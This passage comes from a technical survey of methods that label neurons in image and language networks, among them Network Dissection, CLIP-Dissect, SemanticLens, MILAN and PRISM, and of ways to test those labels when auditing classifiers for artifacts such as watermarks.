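| #31 | Heart outline | 5 |
| #208 | Rib edge | 4 |
| #77 | Lung | −3 |
| #350 | None | 3 |
| #12 | None | 1 |

The two unlabelled neurons have a total relevance of 4, or 40% of the score. In this layer, relevance equals contribution, so setting both neurons to zero would lower the score from 10 to 6. Whether the network would then give a different answer depends on the scores of the other classes.

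Neuron #350 might respond to a genuine sign of an enlarged heart that nobody put on the list, so we can't conclude that 40% of the decision rests on artifacts. We also can't conclude that the other 60% is sound, because "rib edge" might be the wrong name for a neuron that responds to brightness.

The 40% figure also depends on how the analyst calculates it. Ignoring the signs gives a total of 16, of which the unlabelled neurons make up only 25%. The labelling rule matters even more. SemanticLens leaves a neuron unlabelled if no name fits its examples better than empty text does. If a stricter rule removed the label "rib edge", the unlabelled share would rise from 40% to 80% without any change in the network.

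An analyst should look into #350 because it contributes 3 points, whatever the overall percentage is. The analyst should first compare the X-rays in which it contributes a lot with those in which it contributes nothing. If the first group all came from one hospital and the patients in both groups were otherwise similar, the neuron would be a strong candidate for carrying an artifact, even if nobody could say what it responds to.

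## Naming a neuron by matching it to a list of concepts

Labels like "rib edge" can come from a program that compares each neuron with a list of candidate concepts. The program needs to know which images contain each concept. In the oldest of these methods, people outlined objects in the images by hand, while newer methods get this information from CLIP or a similar model. The program then scores how well each concept fits the neuron, and the concept with the highest score becomes the label if its score is high enough.

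### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared neurons with Broden, an image collection they assembled from several annotated datasets. Its labels cover scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. The follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), puts the total at 1,197 concepts. A pixel can belong to several concepts, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "black", "cat" and "leg".

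The program runs every image through the network and records the neuron's activation at every position. It then finds the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. For each image, it enlarges the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the picture and marks the pixels that reach the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for neuron $k$ on image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the outlined region for concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union, added up over the whole dataset:

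$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|} .$$

The neuron gets the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. Suppose a dataset has 100 images of 10,000 pixels each. About 5,000 of the million pixels are then in the neuron's mask, and the scores might look like this:

| Concept | Pixels showing it | Pixels shared with the mask | IoU |
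|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 4,000 | 1,500 | 1,500/7,500 = 0.20 |
| Ladder | 1,000 | 300 | 300/5,700 = 0.05 |
| Grass | 60,000 | 2,500 | 2,500/62,500 = 0.04 |

The label is "fence", although half of the mask lies on grass and less than a third on fences. Grass scores badly because most of the grass lies outside the mask. "Ladder" also passes the cut-off, but the method keeps only the best match.

Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers to check the labels for neurons in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise places. The workers saw 15 image patches for each neuron and said whether a phrase described most of them. The test included only neurons for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37%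 and 82%. The program did worse there because Broden's colours and textures didn't cover enough of the simple patterns that these neurons respond to.

The method also provided evidence against the 2013 claim by Szegedy and colleagues that single neurons are no easier to interpret than random directions. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The mixing was reversible, so it lost no information, but the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. At least in this layer, concepts matched single neurons far more often than chance would explain.

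This method is hard to apply to artifacts, mainly because somebody has to outline them first. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron scores poorly if Broden lacks its concept, and *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to test neuron labels, notes that the method only works with pixel-level annotations.

Even an outlined artifact can be too large or too small. The neuron's mask always covers about 0.5% of all pixels. If every image is annotated for the artifact and the artifact covers a share $c$ of the pixels, the best score that any neuron can reach is

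$$\frac{0.005}{c} \ \text{ if } c \ge 0.005, \qquad \frac{c}{0.005} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is above 0.04 only if $c$ lies between 0.02% and 12.5%. If someone brightened 15% of the X-rays in a dataset, a neuron that responded perfectly to brightness would score at most 0.033 and stay unlabelled. A watermark that covers 1% of the picture in 1% of the images makes up 0.01% of all pixels, so a neuron that detected it could not score above 0.02.

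### Logical formulas

A single concept often summarizes a neuron poorly, so Mu and Andreas (2020) joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. If no pixel in the example above shows both a fence and a ladder, "fence OR ladder" covers 5,000 pixels and shares 1,800 with the mask, which gives an IoU of 1,800/8,200, or 0.22. That is slightly better than "fence" alone, and a reader might guess from the formula that the neuron responds to parallel bars.

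There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the program builds them one concept at a time and keeps only the ten best at each step.

Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some improvement is guaranteed, since the longer search includes the single concepts, but for some neurons the formula changed the meaning of the label. Network Dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula reached 0.17, and it included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports fields in general.

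The researchers also inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 28 had formulas whose words had no obvious connection. One was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images showed that this neuron responds to vertical rails, which all three objects have. Broden has no annotation for rails, so a person had to name the concept.

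Their second experiment looked for shortcuts in a language model. The model took two sentences as input and classified the first as implying the second, contradicting it, or doing neither. The list of concepts contained parts of speech, the 2,000 most common words in the data, and four levels of word overlap between the two sentences.

Unit 99 was active mainly when the two sentences had more than 75% of their words in common, and it raised the score for "implies". This is a shortcut because sentences with the same words, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", can mean different things. Unit 870 tended to be active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not. Unit 15 tended to be active when the second sentence contained words like "sitting" or "sleeping". Both raised the score for "contradicts".

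Mu and Andreas then measured how accurate each network was on the inputs that activated each neuron. In the scene network, accuracy was higher for neurons that the formulas explained well (a correlation of 0.31). In the language network, accuracy was lower for such neurons (a correlation of −0.60). The results differ because Broden lists things that are useful for recognising a scene, while the language list consists of single words and word overlap, which are too simple for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A language neuron that closely matches a formula made of these concepts is probably a shortcut.

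Mu and Andreas put word overlap on the list because earlier research had identified it as a shortcut. Their new finding was that individual neurons encode it. They also used the formulas to choose words and image patches that would activate particular neurons, and inserting these changed the networks' answers in predictable ways. This is better evidence for the formulas than IoU alone.

### CLIP-Dissect

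Outlining concepts in images by hand is slow, and each new concept requires more outlining. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces these outlines with CLIP. Because CLIP learned from images and their captions, it can turn both images and text into vectors, and a text should get a vector similar to that of an image it describes. An analyst can therefore use any collection of images and any list of words.

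For each image $i$ and word $j$, the program multiplies the image's vector $I_i$ by the word's vector $T_j$:

$$P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j .$$

Each column of this table shows how well one word fits each image. The program records the neuron's average activation on each image and looks for the word whose column best matches these activations.

The method for comparing a neuron with the concepts matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng tested several methods on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, whose correct names are the names of their classes. With the 1,000 class names as the list, cosine similarity gave the right name for 16% of the neurons, while the best method gave it for 95%.

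A simpler version of the best option takes the set $B_k$ of images that activate neuron $k$ most and gives word $t$ the score

$$\log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t) .$$

Here $p(t \mid B_k)$ is the probability, according to CLIP, that the word fits all the images in the set. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises words that fit everything. The program estimates $p(t)$ by averaging $p(t \mid B_k)$ over all the neurons it analyses in the layer.

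Suppose the set contains two images, and CLIP gives "object" a probability of 0.5 on each and "ruler" 0.4. The products are 0.25 and 0.16. If the averages over the layer are 0.25 for "object" and 0.01 for "ruler", then with $\lambda = 1$ the scores are log(0.25/0.25) = 0 and log(0.16/0.01) = 2.8, so "ruler" scores higher. The full version uses the top 100 images and gives less weight to lower-ranked ones. The penalty makes an artifact harder to name when many neurons respond to it. If half the layer responded to rulers, the average for "ruler" would be at least 0.08, and its score would fall to 0.7 or less.

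Oikarinen and Weng compared their method, CLIP-Dissect, with Network Dissection on 267 output neurons of a scene classifier, using Broden's images and concepts for both. CLIP-Dissect named 58% correctly and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection had access to the annotations. CLIP-Dissect also labeled five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. Hidden neurons are harder to score because they have no official name. The researchers judged CLIP-Dissect's labels a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

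CLIP-Dissect can sometimes find the right name for a neuron even if none of the images it uses show the concept. Oikarinen and Weng ran it with CIFAR-100, whose small pictures include no birds or dogs. It still named the correct species for 22 of 59 bird output neurons and the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog output neurons. The neuron for the little blue heron, for instance, was most active on pictures of things such as dolphins and dinosaurs, which CLIP must have scored as comparatively heron-like. This could help an analyst who has no images containing the artifact, but only if the artifact's name is on the list.

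The researchers describe several limits of the method. It ignores where in the image a neuron is active, which makes simple, local patterns harder to detect, and it sometimes gives a neuron an overly complex label. It works only where CLIP works, so it may fail on specialised material such as astronomical images. Some neurons are also too complicated for a short label, or respond to different things at different levels of activation. The invented grass neuron is one of these, and a method that relies on the top 100 images would miss its response to watermarks.

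### SemanticLens

In SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues also use a model like CLIP, but they crop the example images before comparing them with text. For each neuron, they take the 30 images that activate it most and use CRP to measure how much each pixel contributes to the activation. They then crop each image to the region where pixels have at least 1% of the highest relevance. This should stop the sky above a palm tree from influencing the label.

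A model $F$ turns each crop $x_i$ into a vector. The average of these $n$ vectors represents the neuron:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i) .$$

The same model turns each name on the list into a vector $\tau_t$, and an empty prompt into a vector $\tau_\varnothing$. The score of name $t$ for neuron $k$ is

$$a_k(t) = \cos(\vartheta_k, \tau_t) - \cos(\vartheta_k, \tau_\varnothing) .$$

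The empty prompt is necessary because a similarity of, for example, 0.25 means little on its own. The researchers put each name into phrases like "an image of a close up of" a ruler. Without the word "ruler," the phrase still has some similarity to almost any picture. A name is evidence about the neuron only if it raises the similarity above that level.

Some invented similarities show the effect:

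| | "Ruler" | "Hair" | Empty prompt | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Neuron B | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Neuron C | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

"Ruler" is the closest name for all three neurons. Subtracting the empty prompt's score lowers every name's score for a neuron by the same amount, so it doesn't change which name is closest, but it does determine whether the neuron gets a label. Neuron B stays unlabelled because "ruler" fits its images less well than the empty prompt does. Dreyer and colleagues required a score of at least 0.01 in one analysis and 0.025 in another, so neuron C would have a label in the first but not in the second.

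The same scores let an analyst search for neurons by name. Here the subtraction does change the order. A search for "ruler" puts A first with the subtraction and C first without it. Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet50 for "person" and found neurons for hijabs (#1216) and dark skin (#1454). The network used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums. A search for "watermark" returned neurons that respond to watermarks and other overlaid text. Earlier studies had found such neurons more or less by chance. Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens*, a web page by the researchers' institute, compares the search function to a search engine.

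Averaging makes the label less sensitive to stray details, but it can produce misleading names for polysemantic neurons. For the neuron with two examples of printed letters, (1, 0), and two of orcas, (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. A name with the vector (0.7, 0.7) would have a similarity of 1 and be chosen, even if it described neither letters nor orcas.

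### How good the labels are

To test the labels, Dreyer and colleagues adapted a procedure from *CoSy*. They generated 40 pictures for each name on a list and measured a neuron's average activation on each set. A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the neuron more than those of any other name on the list, and 0 if they activate it least. The table gives average scores for 200 neurons in the last feature layer of a ResNet50. Like Network Dissection, INVERT is a labelling method that needs annotated images.

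| List of names | Random labels | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes (1,000) | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Broden (1,344) | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| PACO, objects and their parts (531) | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

All the methods did much better than random labelling, and none was best on every list. SemanticLens did worse on a VGG16, where it scored 0.39 with Broden's names and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.49.

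But a wrong label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on watermarks, 3 on spider webs, 1 on ladders and 0.5 on mugs. If the list contains only "spider web", "ladder" and "mug", then "spider web" scores a perfect 1. The test only compares the names on the list with each other, so it can't detect that the right one is missing.

### From unlabelled neurons to an audit

The ox analysis described earlier shows how a missing name can lead to a discovery. The researchers compared the neurons with 56 names, mostly for the animal's parts, fur, breeds, work and the places where it lives. The list included "pulling carts" and "Hinduism" but not Indian people, palm trees or watermarks, which turned up among the unlabelled neurons.

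The neurons were #179 for Indian people, #1569 for palm trees and #800 for watermarks. Dreyer and colleagues place them in "layer 3", which is the fourth and last block of ResNet50 because they count the blocks from zero. That block has 2,048 channels, whereas the third block of a standard ResNet50 has only 1,024 and could not contain #1569. They also use #179 for the neuron labelled "long fur", so that number is unreliable.

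The researchers then looked for other classes that depended on these neurons. The neuron for Indian people was also highly relevant for "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", and the one for palm trees for "thatch", "bell cote" and "swim trunks". The watermark neuron was relevant for "bulletproof vest" and "safe", among others. Achtibat and colleagues, studying a different network, had found watermarks on a picture of a safe, which suggests that the cause is ImageNet's pictures rather than a quirk of one training run.

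Dreyer and colleagues then turned the list into an audit. They wrote one set of names for valid concepts, such as "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and another for spurious ones, which now included "indian person", "palm tree" and "copyright watermark". Each neuron got two scores, one for its closest valid name and one for its closest spurious name:

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{t \in \text{valid}} a_k(t), \qquad a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{t \in \text{spurious}} a_k(t) .$$

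Ideally, every relevant neuron has a positive valid score and a negative spurious one. A positive spurious score is a warning, and a neuron with two negative scores needs inspection. Previously unlabelled neurons could get a name because somebody had looked at their images and added the missing words.

The researchers extended the audit to 26 more ImageNet classes, checking how well the relevant neurons matched valid concepts. In every class, some relevant neurons responded to spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum".

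Some of the 26 classes may not have a serious problem, because a single relevant neuron is enough for a class to fail, and some reliance on the background is normal in a network trained on photographs. Measuring how much harm a neuron does requires a test like the one with generated pictures for oxen.

Passing the audit would not have been reassuring either. "Long fur" was on the list of valid concepts for oxen, so a neuron that responds to long-furred animals on green grass could pass.

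### Searching a melanoma network for known artifacts

The melanoma case shows what this method can do when people already know which artifacts to expect. Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. They used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions because the candidate names included medical terms such as "blue-white veil".

The valid names came partly from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to spot melanoma. The letters stand for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving, which gave names such as "asymmetric lesion" and "ragged border". The spurious names came from artifacts reported in earlier studies: hairs, band-aids, red skin, rulers, skin markings and dark corners.

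The matching found valid neurons, including some for blue-white veils and irregular streaks. It also found neurons #403 for a measurement scale, #508 for blue band-aids and #272 for red skin. Red skin and band-aids were strongly relevant for the answer "other", so a band-aid next to a melanoma could lead the network to miss it. Rulers were slightly more relevant for "melanoma".

Retraining this network corrected it much better than removing the 40 neurons with spurious labels. But the researchers also used those neurons in the retraining. They looked at the images that activated the neurons most and removed the ones with artifacts from the training data.

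A label therefore seems more useful for finding the affected images than for deciding which neurons to delete. An analyst needs only one good ruler neuron to find images with rulers, whereas deletion requires finding nearly all the ruler neurons. But both corrections started from the same list of suspected artifacts. If the network had also relied on an unlisted artifact, such as a camera's colour balance, neither correction would have targeted it.

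### An artifact that is not on the list

When the right name is missing from the list, a neuron may stay unlabelled or get the nearest wrong name. A wrong name is worse for an analyst because it looks the same as a right one. In a mild example from Bau and colleagues, a person described a neuron as responding to "horizontal lines", but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". Labelling a neuron that responds to brightness as "rib" would be a more serious mistake, because the analyst would miss the artifact and think the neuron detects a valid concept.

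Adding names to the list helps if one of them is right, but makes a wrong label more likely if they are all wrong. Suppose the wrong names for a neuron have independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 56 wrong names would score about 0.003 on average, and the best of 20,000 about 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.01, the neuron would usually stay unlabelled with the short list but would almost certainly get a wrong label with the long one.

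A fixed list of concepts can help find artifacts that aren't on it, because the neurons that match nothing on the list may include those that carry the artifacts. It is much easier to describe what a network should use than everything it might use by mistake. An analyst can therefore list the valid concepts, rank the unmatched neurons by relevance and look at the top few. Dreyer and colleagues found the artifacts in the ox class this way, including ones they had not thought of.

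How well this works depends on the network. In the ResNet50, a single neuron accounted for up to 60.8% of the relevance for "ox", so a few neurons deserved most of the attention. In a VGG16, no neuron exceeded 8%, and many of the unlabelled ones were polysemantic or abstract. The VGG16 therefore leaves more unlabelled neurons to interpret, and each one is harder to interpret.

The remainder also leaves out mislabelled artifact neurons. Checking a sample of the labelled neurons would catch some of these, and it is best to start with highly relevant neurons that only just passed the cut-off.

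## Describing a neuron in free text and testing the description

A method that picks a neuron's name from a fixed list can only use the names on that list. Some methods instead generate a description from scratch, which can be anything that fits in a sentence, such as "faint white lettering across the picture." But a fluent description can still be wrong, and a sentence is harder to check than a single word.

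### MILAN

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that learns to describe neurons the way people do. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models and found the 15 images that activated each one most. For each neuron, three crowd workers saw these images with the most active regions highlighted and described what the regions had in common. The researchers trained a captioning model on these descriptions so that it could describe new neurons.

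If $E$ is the set of highlighted regions and $d$ is a possible description, MILAN looks for the $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d) .$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe these regions as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for an arbitrary neuron. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the regions, which measures how much more likely the description becomes once someone has seen the regions. As in CLIP-Dissect's score, the second term penalises generic descriptions, such as "objects".

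The full penalty causes a different problem, because it also favours odd phrases that hardly anyone would use. Hernandez and colleagues therefore set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and applied the formula only to the descriptions that the captioning model already considered likely. Some invented probabilities for a neuron that responds to printed words show why a small penalty works better than none or a full one:

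| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Score, $\lambda = 0$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Objects" | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0 | −1.84 |
| "Printed text" | 0.08 | 0.01 | −2.53 | 2.08 | −1.60 |
| "Lettering signage letterings" | 0.001 | 0.00002 | −6.91 | 3.91 | −4.74 |

"Objects" wins without a penalty, the garbled phrase wins with the full penalty, and "printed text" wins with $\lambda = 0.2$.

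To test MILAN, the researchers left one network out of the training data and compared MILAN's descriptions of its neurons with the ones people had written. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Across four networks, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and the captioning model without the penalty between 0.27 and 0.34. A high score means MILAN's descriptions are close in meaning to what people write after seeing 15 images, so if people miss an artifact in those images, a program that imitates them perfectly will miss it too.

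Some of MILAN's mistakes would matter a lot in a search for artifacts. It labeled a neuron that responded to crowds "athletes", which described the surroundings of the highlighted regions rather than the regions themselves. Its description of a neuron that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. When a concept was missing from its training data, it sometimes produced a vague phrase, such as "similar color patterns" for a neuron that people had described as responding to sea life.

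Descriptions also make neurons searchable. Hernandez and colleagues examined 12 classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces. They searched the neuron descriptions for words such as "face" and "eyes" and checked the matches by hand. They still found 142 neurons that responded to faces, compared with 213 in the same kinds of network trained on unblurred photographs.

### Removing the neurons described as "text"

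Hernandez and colleagues used the same kind of search on an artifact they had planted. They trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each, and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half the images. In the test images, they wrote a random, usually wrong, class name in that corner. The network classified 58.8% of these images correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without the misleading text.

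MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 neurons contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers removed these 300 one at a time and measured how far accuracy fell on a set of validation images. They then deleted the neurons cumulatively, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the images with misleading text had risen by 4.9 percentage points, to 63.7%. When they applied the same procedure to all the neurons, regardless of description, the gain was less than one point.

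The comparison shows that the descriptions contained useful information about which neurons to delete. But the gain was less than half of the 11.1 points lost to the misleading text. The researchers also needed images with misleading text to know that 13 was a good place to stop. Without those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

The ranking may have limited the result. The validation images came from the training data, where the text in the corner was always correct. A neuron that the network relied on heavily to read the text would have helped on those images, so it would have ranked as important and probably stayed in the network. The result therefore doesn't show how well the network would do without its most influential text neurons.

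The researchers had added the text themselves, so they knew the network had an artifact to find. But they did not know the right description of any particular neuron, and they chose the three search words knowing what they were looking for.

### Describe-and-Dissect

MILAN never checks its description against the neuron. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, added such a check. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, uses existing models and needs no training of its own:

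1. It adds crops of the most active regions to the image collection, so that the neuron's top images can include both whole scenes and details.
2. A captioning model describes each top image, and a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) summarises what most of the captions have in common. This gives five candidate descriptions.
3. An image generator draws ten pictures for each candidate. The program runs them through the network and ranks them by how strongly they activate the neuron.

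Bai and colleagues say the generated pictures help distinguish a neuron that detects a concept from one that only appears to because of a spurious correlation in the images. Suppose a neuron responds to watermarks, and all its top images show horses with a watermark. Generated pictures of horses would probably have no watermark and would not activate the neuron, so "horse" should rank below "watermark".

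However, the final score also depends on how much the generated pictures resemble the neuron's original top images. For candidate $j$ of $N$, it is

$$(N - \text{rank}_j) \times E_j ,$$

where $\text{rank}_j$ is 1 for the candidate whose pictures activate the neuron most, and $E_j$ is the average similarity between its pictures and the top images, according to CLIP. Suppose "watermark" ranks first with a similarity of 0.55, and "horse" ranks second with 0.80, because pictures of horses look more like the top images. With five candidates, "watermark" scores 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 and "horse" scores 3 × 0.80 = 2.4. The method would pick "horse", although the pictures of watermarks activated the neuron more.

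"Watermark" also has to be among the five candidates. A caption for a photograph usually mentions the horse and the field but may omit pale lettering or a change of brightness, in which case the program has only wrong descriptions to choose from.

In a user study, crowd workers picked Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions as the best more than twice as often as those of the next best method. This shows that people prefer these descriptions, but not that they predict what the neuron does.

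### MAIA, an agent that runs experiments

Describe-and-Dissect runs one fixed experiment, whereas MAIA (Shaham et al., 2024) uses a language model to design experiments, examine the results and decide what to try next. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they used an open-source version of MAIA.

The agent writes short Python programs that can fetch the images that activate a unit most, generate new images, and edit existing ones. The programs can also measure the unit's activation on any of these images and produce a heatmap of where it responds. The agent stops when it has a final description, or when it is prompted to conclude after 25 rounds. It also has to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 and explain the score.

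The instructions tell the agent to treat an object's name as a starting hypothesis. It should then test whether the activation depends on shape, texture, colour, one part of the object or the background, for example by recolouring an image and measuring again. Such edits work well for detecting artifacts. If erasing a watermark from an image of a horse removes the activation but erasing the horse does not, the watermark is responsible.

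The agent still needs a reason to try the right edit. In this version it starts from a written summary of the four most activating images, because the images would not fit into the model's input. If the summary is "horses in a field", with no mention of the watermark, the agent may use all its rounds on horses.

Running such experiments on every unit in a large network takes a lot of compute, so Stammer and colleagues first reduce the number of units. Their method, AnyBottle, builds a small classifier that imitates a larger one, using only as many features of a sparse autoencoder as the task requires. For a set of photographs in ten classes, it needed 34 of 8,192 features, so the agent only had to name those.

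Some of the names were still wrong. The agent called one feature a "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but when Stammer and colleagues looked at the images themselves, they noticed that several showed a gripped handle that more plausibly belonged to a chainsaw. They recommend that a person check every name, which is realistic for a few dozen features but not for thousands. They also warn that if the larger classifier relies on an artifact, the small one will learn to rely on it too.

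### Several descriptions for one neuron

A polysemantic neuron needs more than one description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents PRISM, a method that gives each neuron in a language model five descriptions. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and asks a language model to describe each group separately. If the five descriptions are similar, the neuron probably has one meaning.

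Earlier work had called neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

The same approach could reveal an artifact that shares a neuron with a more common concept, as long as PRISM samples inputs containing each. If 70 of a neuron's top 100 images showed grass and 30 showed a watermark, a single summary would probably mention only grass, while describing the two groups separately would give the watermark its own description.

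But the invented grass neuron's 100 watermark images ranked between 401st and 500th out of 10,000, so the top 1% contains only grass, and all five descriptions would be about grass. Sampling from the top 10% instead would give 900 images of grass and 100 with a watermark, which is enough for the watermark images to form a group.

Whether that group forms would also depend on how the program compares the inputs. PRISM compares whole excerpts of up to 512 tokens. A similar program for images might group a watermarked safe with other safes and a watermarked mop with other mops, leaving no group for watermarks. Cropping each image to the region that activates the neuron would help.

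Another option is to write one label with several parts. The closing prompt that Stammer and colleagues took from the open-source agent includes an instruction to list the concepts, joined by "OR", if a unit responds to more than one. Such a label resembles the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas, but without a fixed vocabulary. The prompt is used when the agent has not finished after 25 rounds, and the researchers did not test whether the resulting labels were complete. An agent that never came across the watermark would have no reason to write "grass OR watermark".

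### Testing a label in both directions

A good label should predict which inputs activate a neuron and which do not. Suppose a neuron is active on 500 of 10,000 images, and an analyst considers three labels for it:

| Label | Images that show it | Of these, images that activate the neuron | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Text" | 100 | 90 | 90% | 18% | 0.18 |
| "Thin pale lines" | 600 | 480 | 80% | 96% | 0.77 |
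| "Object" | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 100% | 0.05 |

Precision here is the share of concept images that activate the neuron. Recall is the share of the neuron's active images that show the concept. The label "text" has high precision because the neuron responds to nearly every image with text, but its recall is low because 410 of the 500 active images contain no text. An analyst who trusted the label and removed all text from the images would be surprised that the neuron still responded to whiskers and spiders' webs.

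Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out that a very common test measures only recall. People look at a neuron's most activating images and say whether the label fits them, so a label as broad as "object" would get a perfect score. Their paper, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, classes the user study for Describe-and-Dissect as a close variant of this test.

### CoSy

CoSy, the 2024 method that Dreyer and colleagues adapted to compare labels, tests a label with generated images. In its original form, it compares the neuron's activations on these images with those on a set of control images, using two scores. One is the AUC (another name for the AUROC), which measures how well the activations separate the two sets. The other, the mean activation difference (MAD), is

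$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{label}} - \bar a_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}} ,$$

where $\bar a_{\text{label}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{control}}$ are the average activations on the two sets and $s_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation on the control images.

The label "text" from the example above would do well on both scores, since about 90% of the generated images would activate the neuron, compared with only about 5% of the controls. CoSy doesn't test the other images that activate the neuron, so it can't detect that the label explains less than a fifth of them.

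The PRISM paper adapts CoSy to text and uses it to compare PRISM's five descriptions of each neuron with the single description from an earlier method, GPT-Explain. The table shows the average AUC for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

| Descriptions | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM, with descriptions swapped at random between neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

PRISM's best description scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for GPT-Explain's single description. Some of that advantage could come from having several chances to find a description that fits, since the best of five randomly assigned descriptions scored 0.65. PRISM's score is well above that, which is evidence that at least one of its descriptions usually fits. Its average description scored hardly better than GPT-Explain's, and in Llama 3.1 8B the average was only 0.52, barely better than guessing.

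### Two sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores used to evaluate neuron descriptions. They brought 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework, in which each method compares a neuron's activations with a record of which inputs show the described concept. They then damaged this record and checked whether the score fell.

The Missing Labels Test makes a concept too narrow by removing half of its labels at random. The Extra Labels Test makes it too broad by adding labels to inputs that don't show the concept. To illustrate how the tests affect each score, we can use an invented neuron that has an activation of 1 on all 100 images with text and 0 on the other 9,900, so "text" describes it exactly.

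| Score | Correct labels | 50 labels removed | 100 false labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Difference in average activation | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IoU falls by half when the concept becomes too broad or too narrow. Recall doesn't change in the first case, and precision doesn't change in the second. AUC and the difference in average activation barely change when labels are missing, because the 50 images that lost their label still activate the neuron but are grouped with 9,900 that don't.

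Only five of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues tested passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC. The F1-score combines precision and recall, and AUPRC summarises them over all activation thresholds. Both of CoSy's scores failed, as did a common shortcut for language models that computes the correlation using only the top inputs and a random sample of the rest.

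The researchers describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests remove and add labels at random, whereas an artifact is correlated with the object it appears with. A score can pass both tests and still give a high value to the wrong one of the two.

### How stable a label is

A neuron's label can also depend on which images the analyst uses. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives an example from a ResNet-50, where CLIP-Dissect labelled the same neuron "merchandising" with 100 images and "signage" with 50,000.

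They proved how far such a choice can go wrong. Suppose a program tests $|C|$ names on $n$ randomly drawn images and keeps the one with the highest score. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true score of that name is no more than $2r$ below that of the best name on the list. If the score is accuracy (the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree),

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

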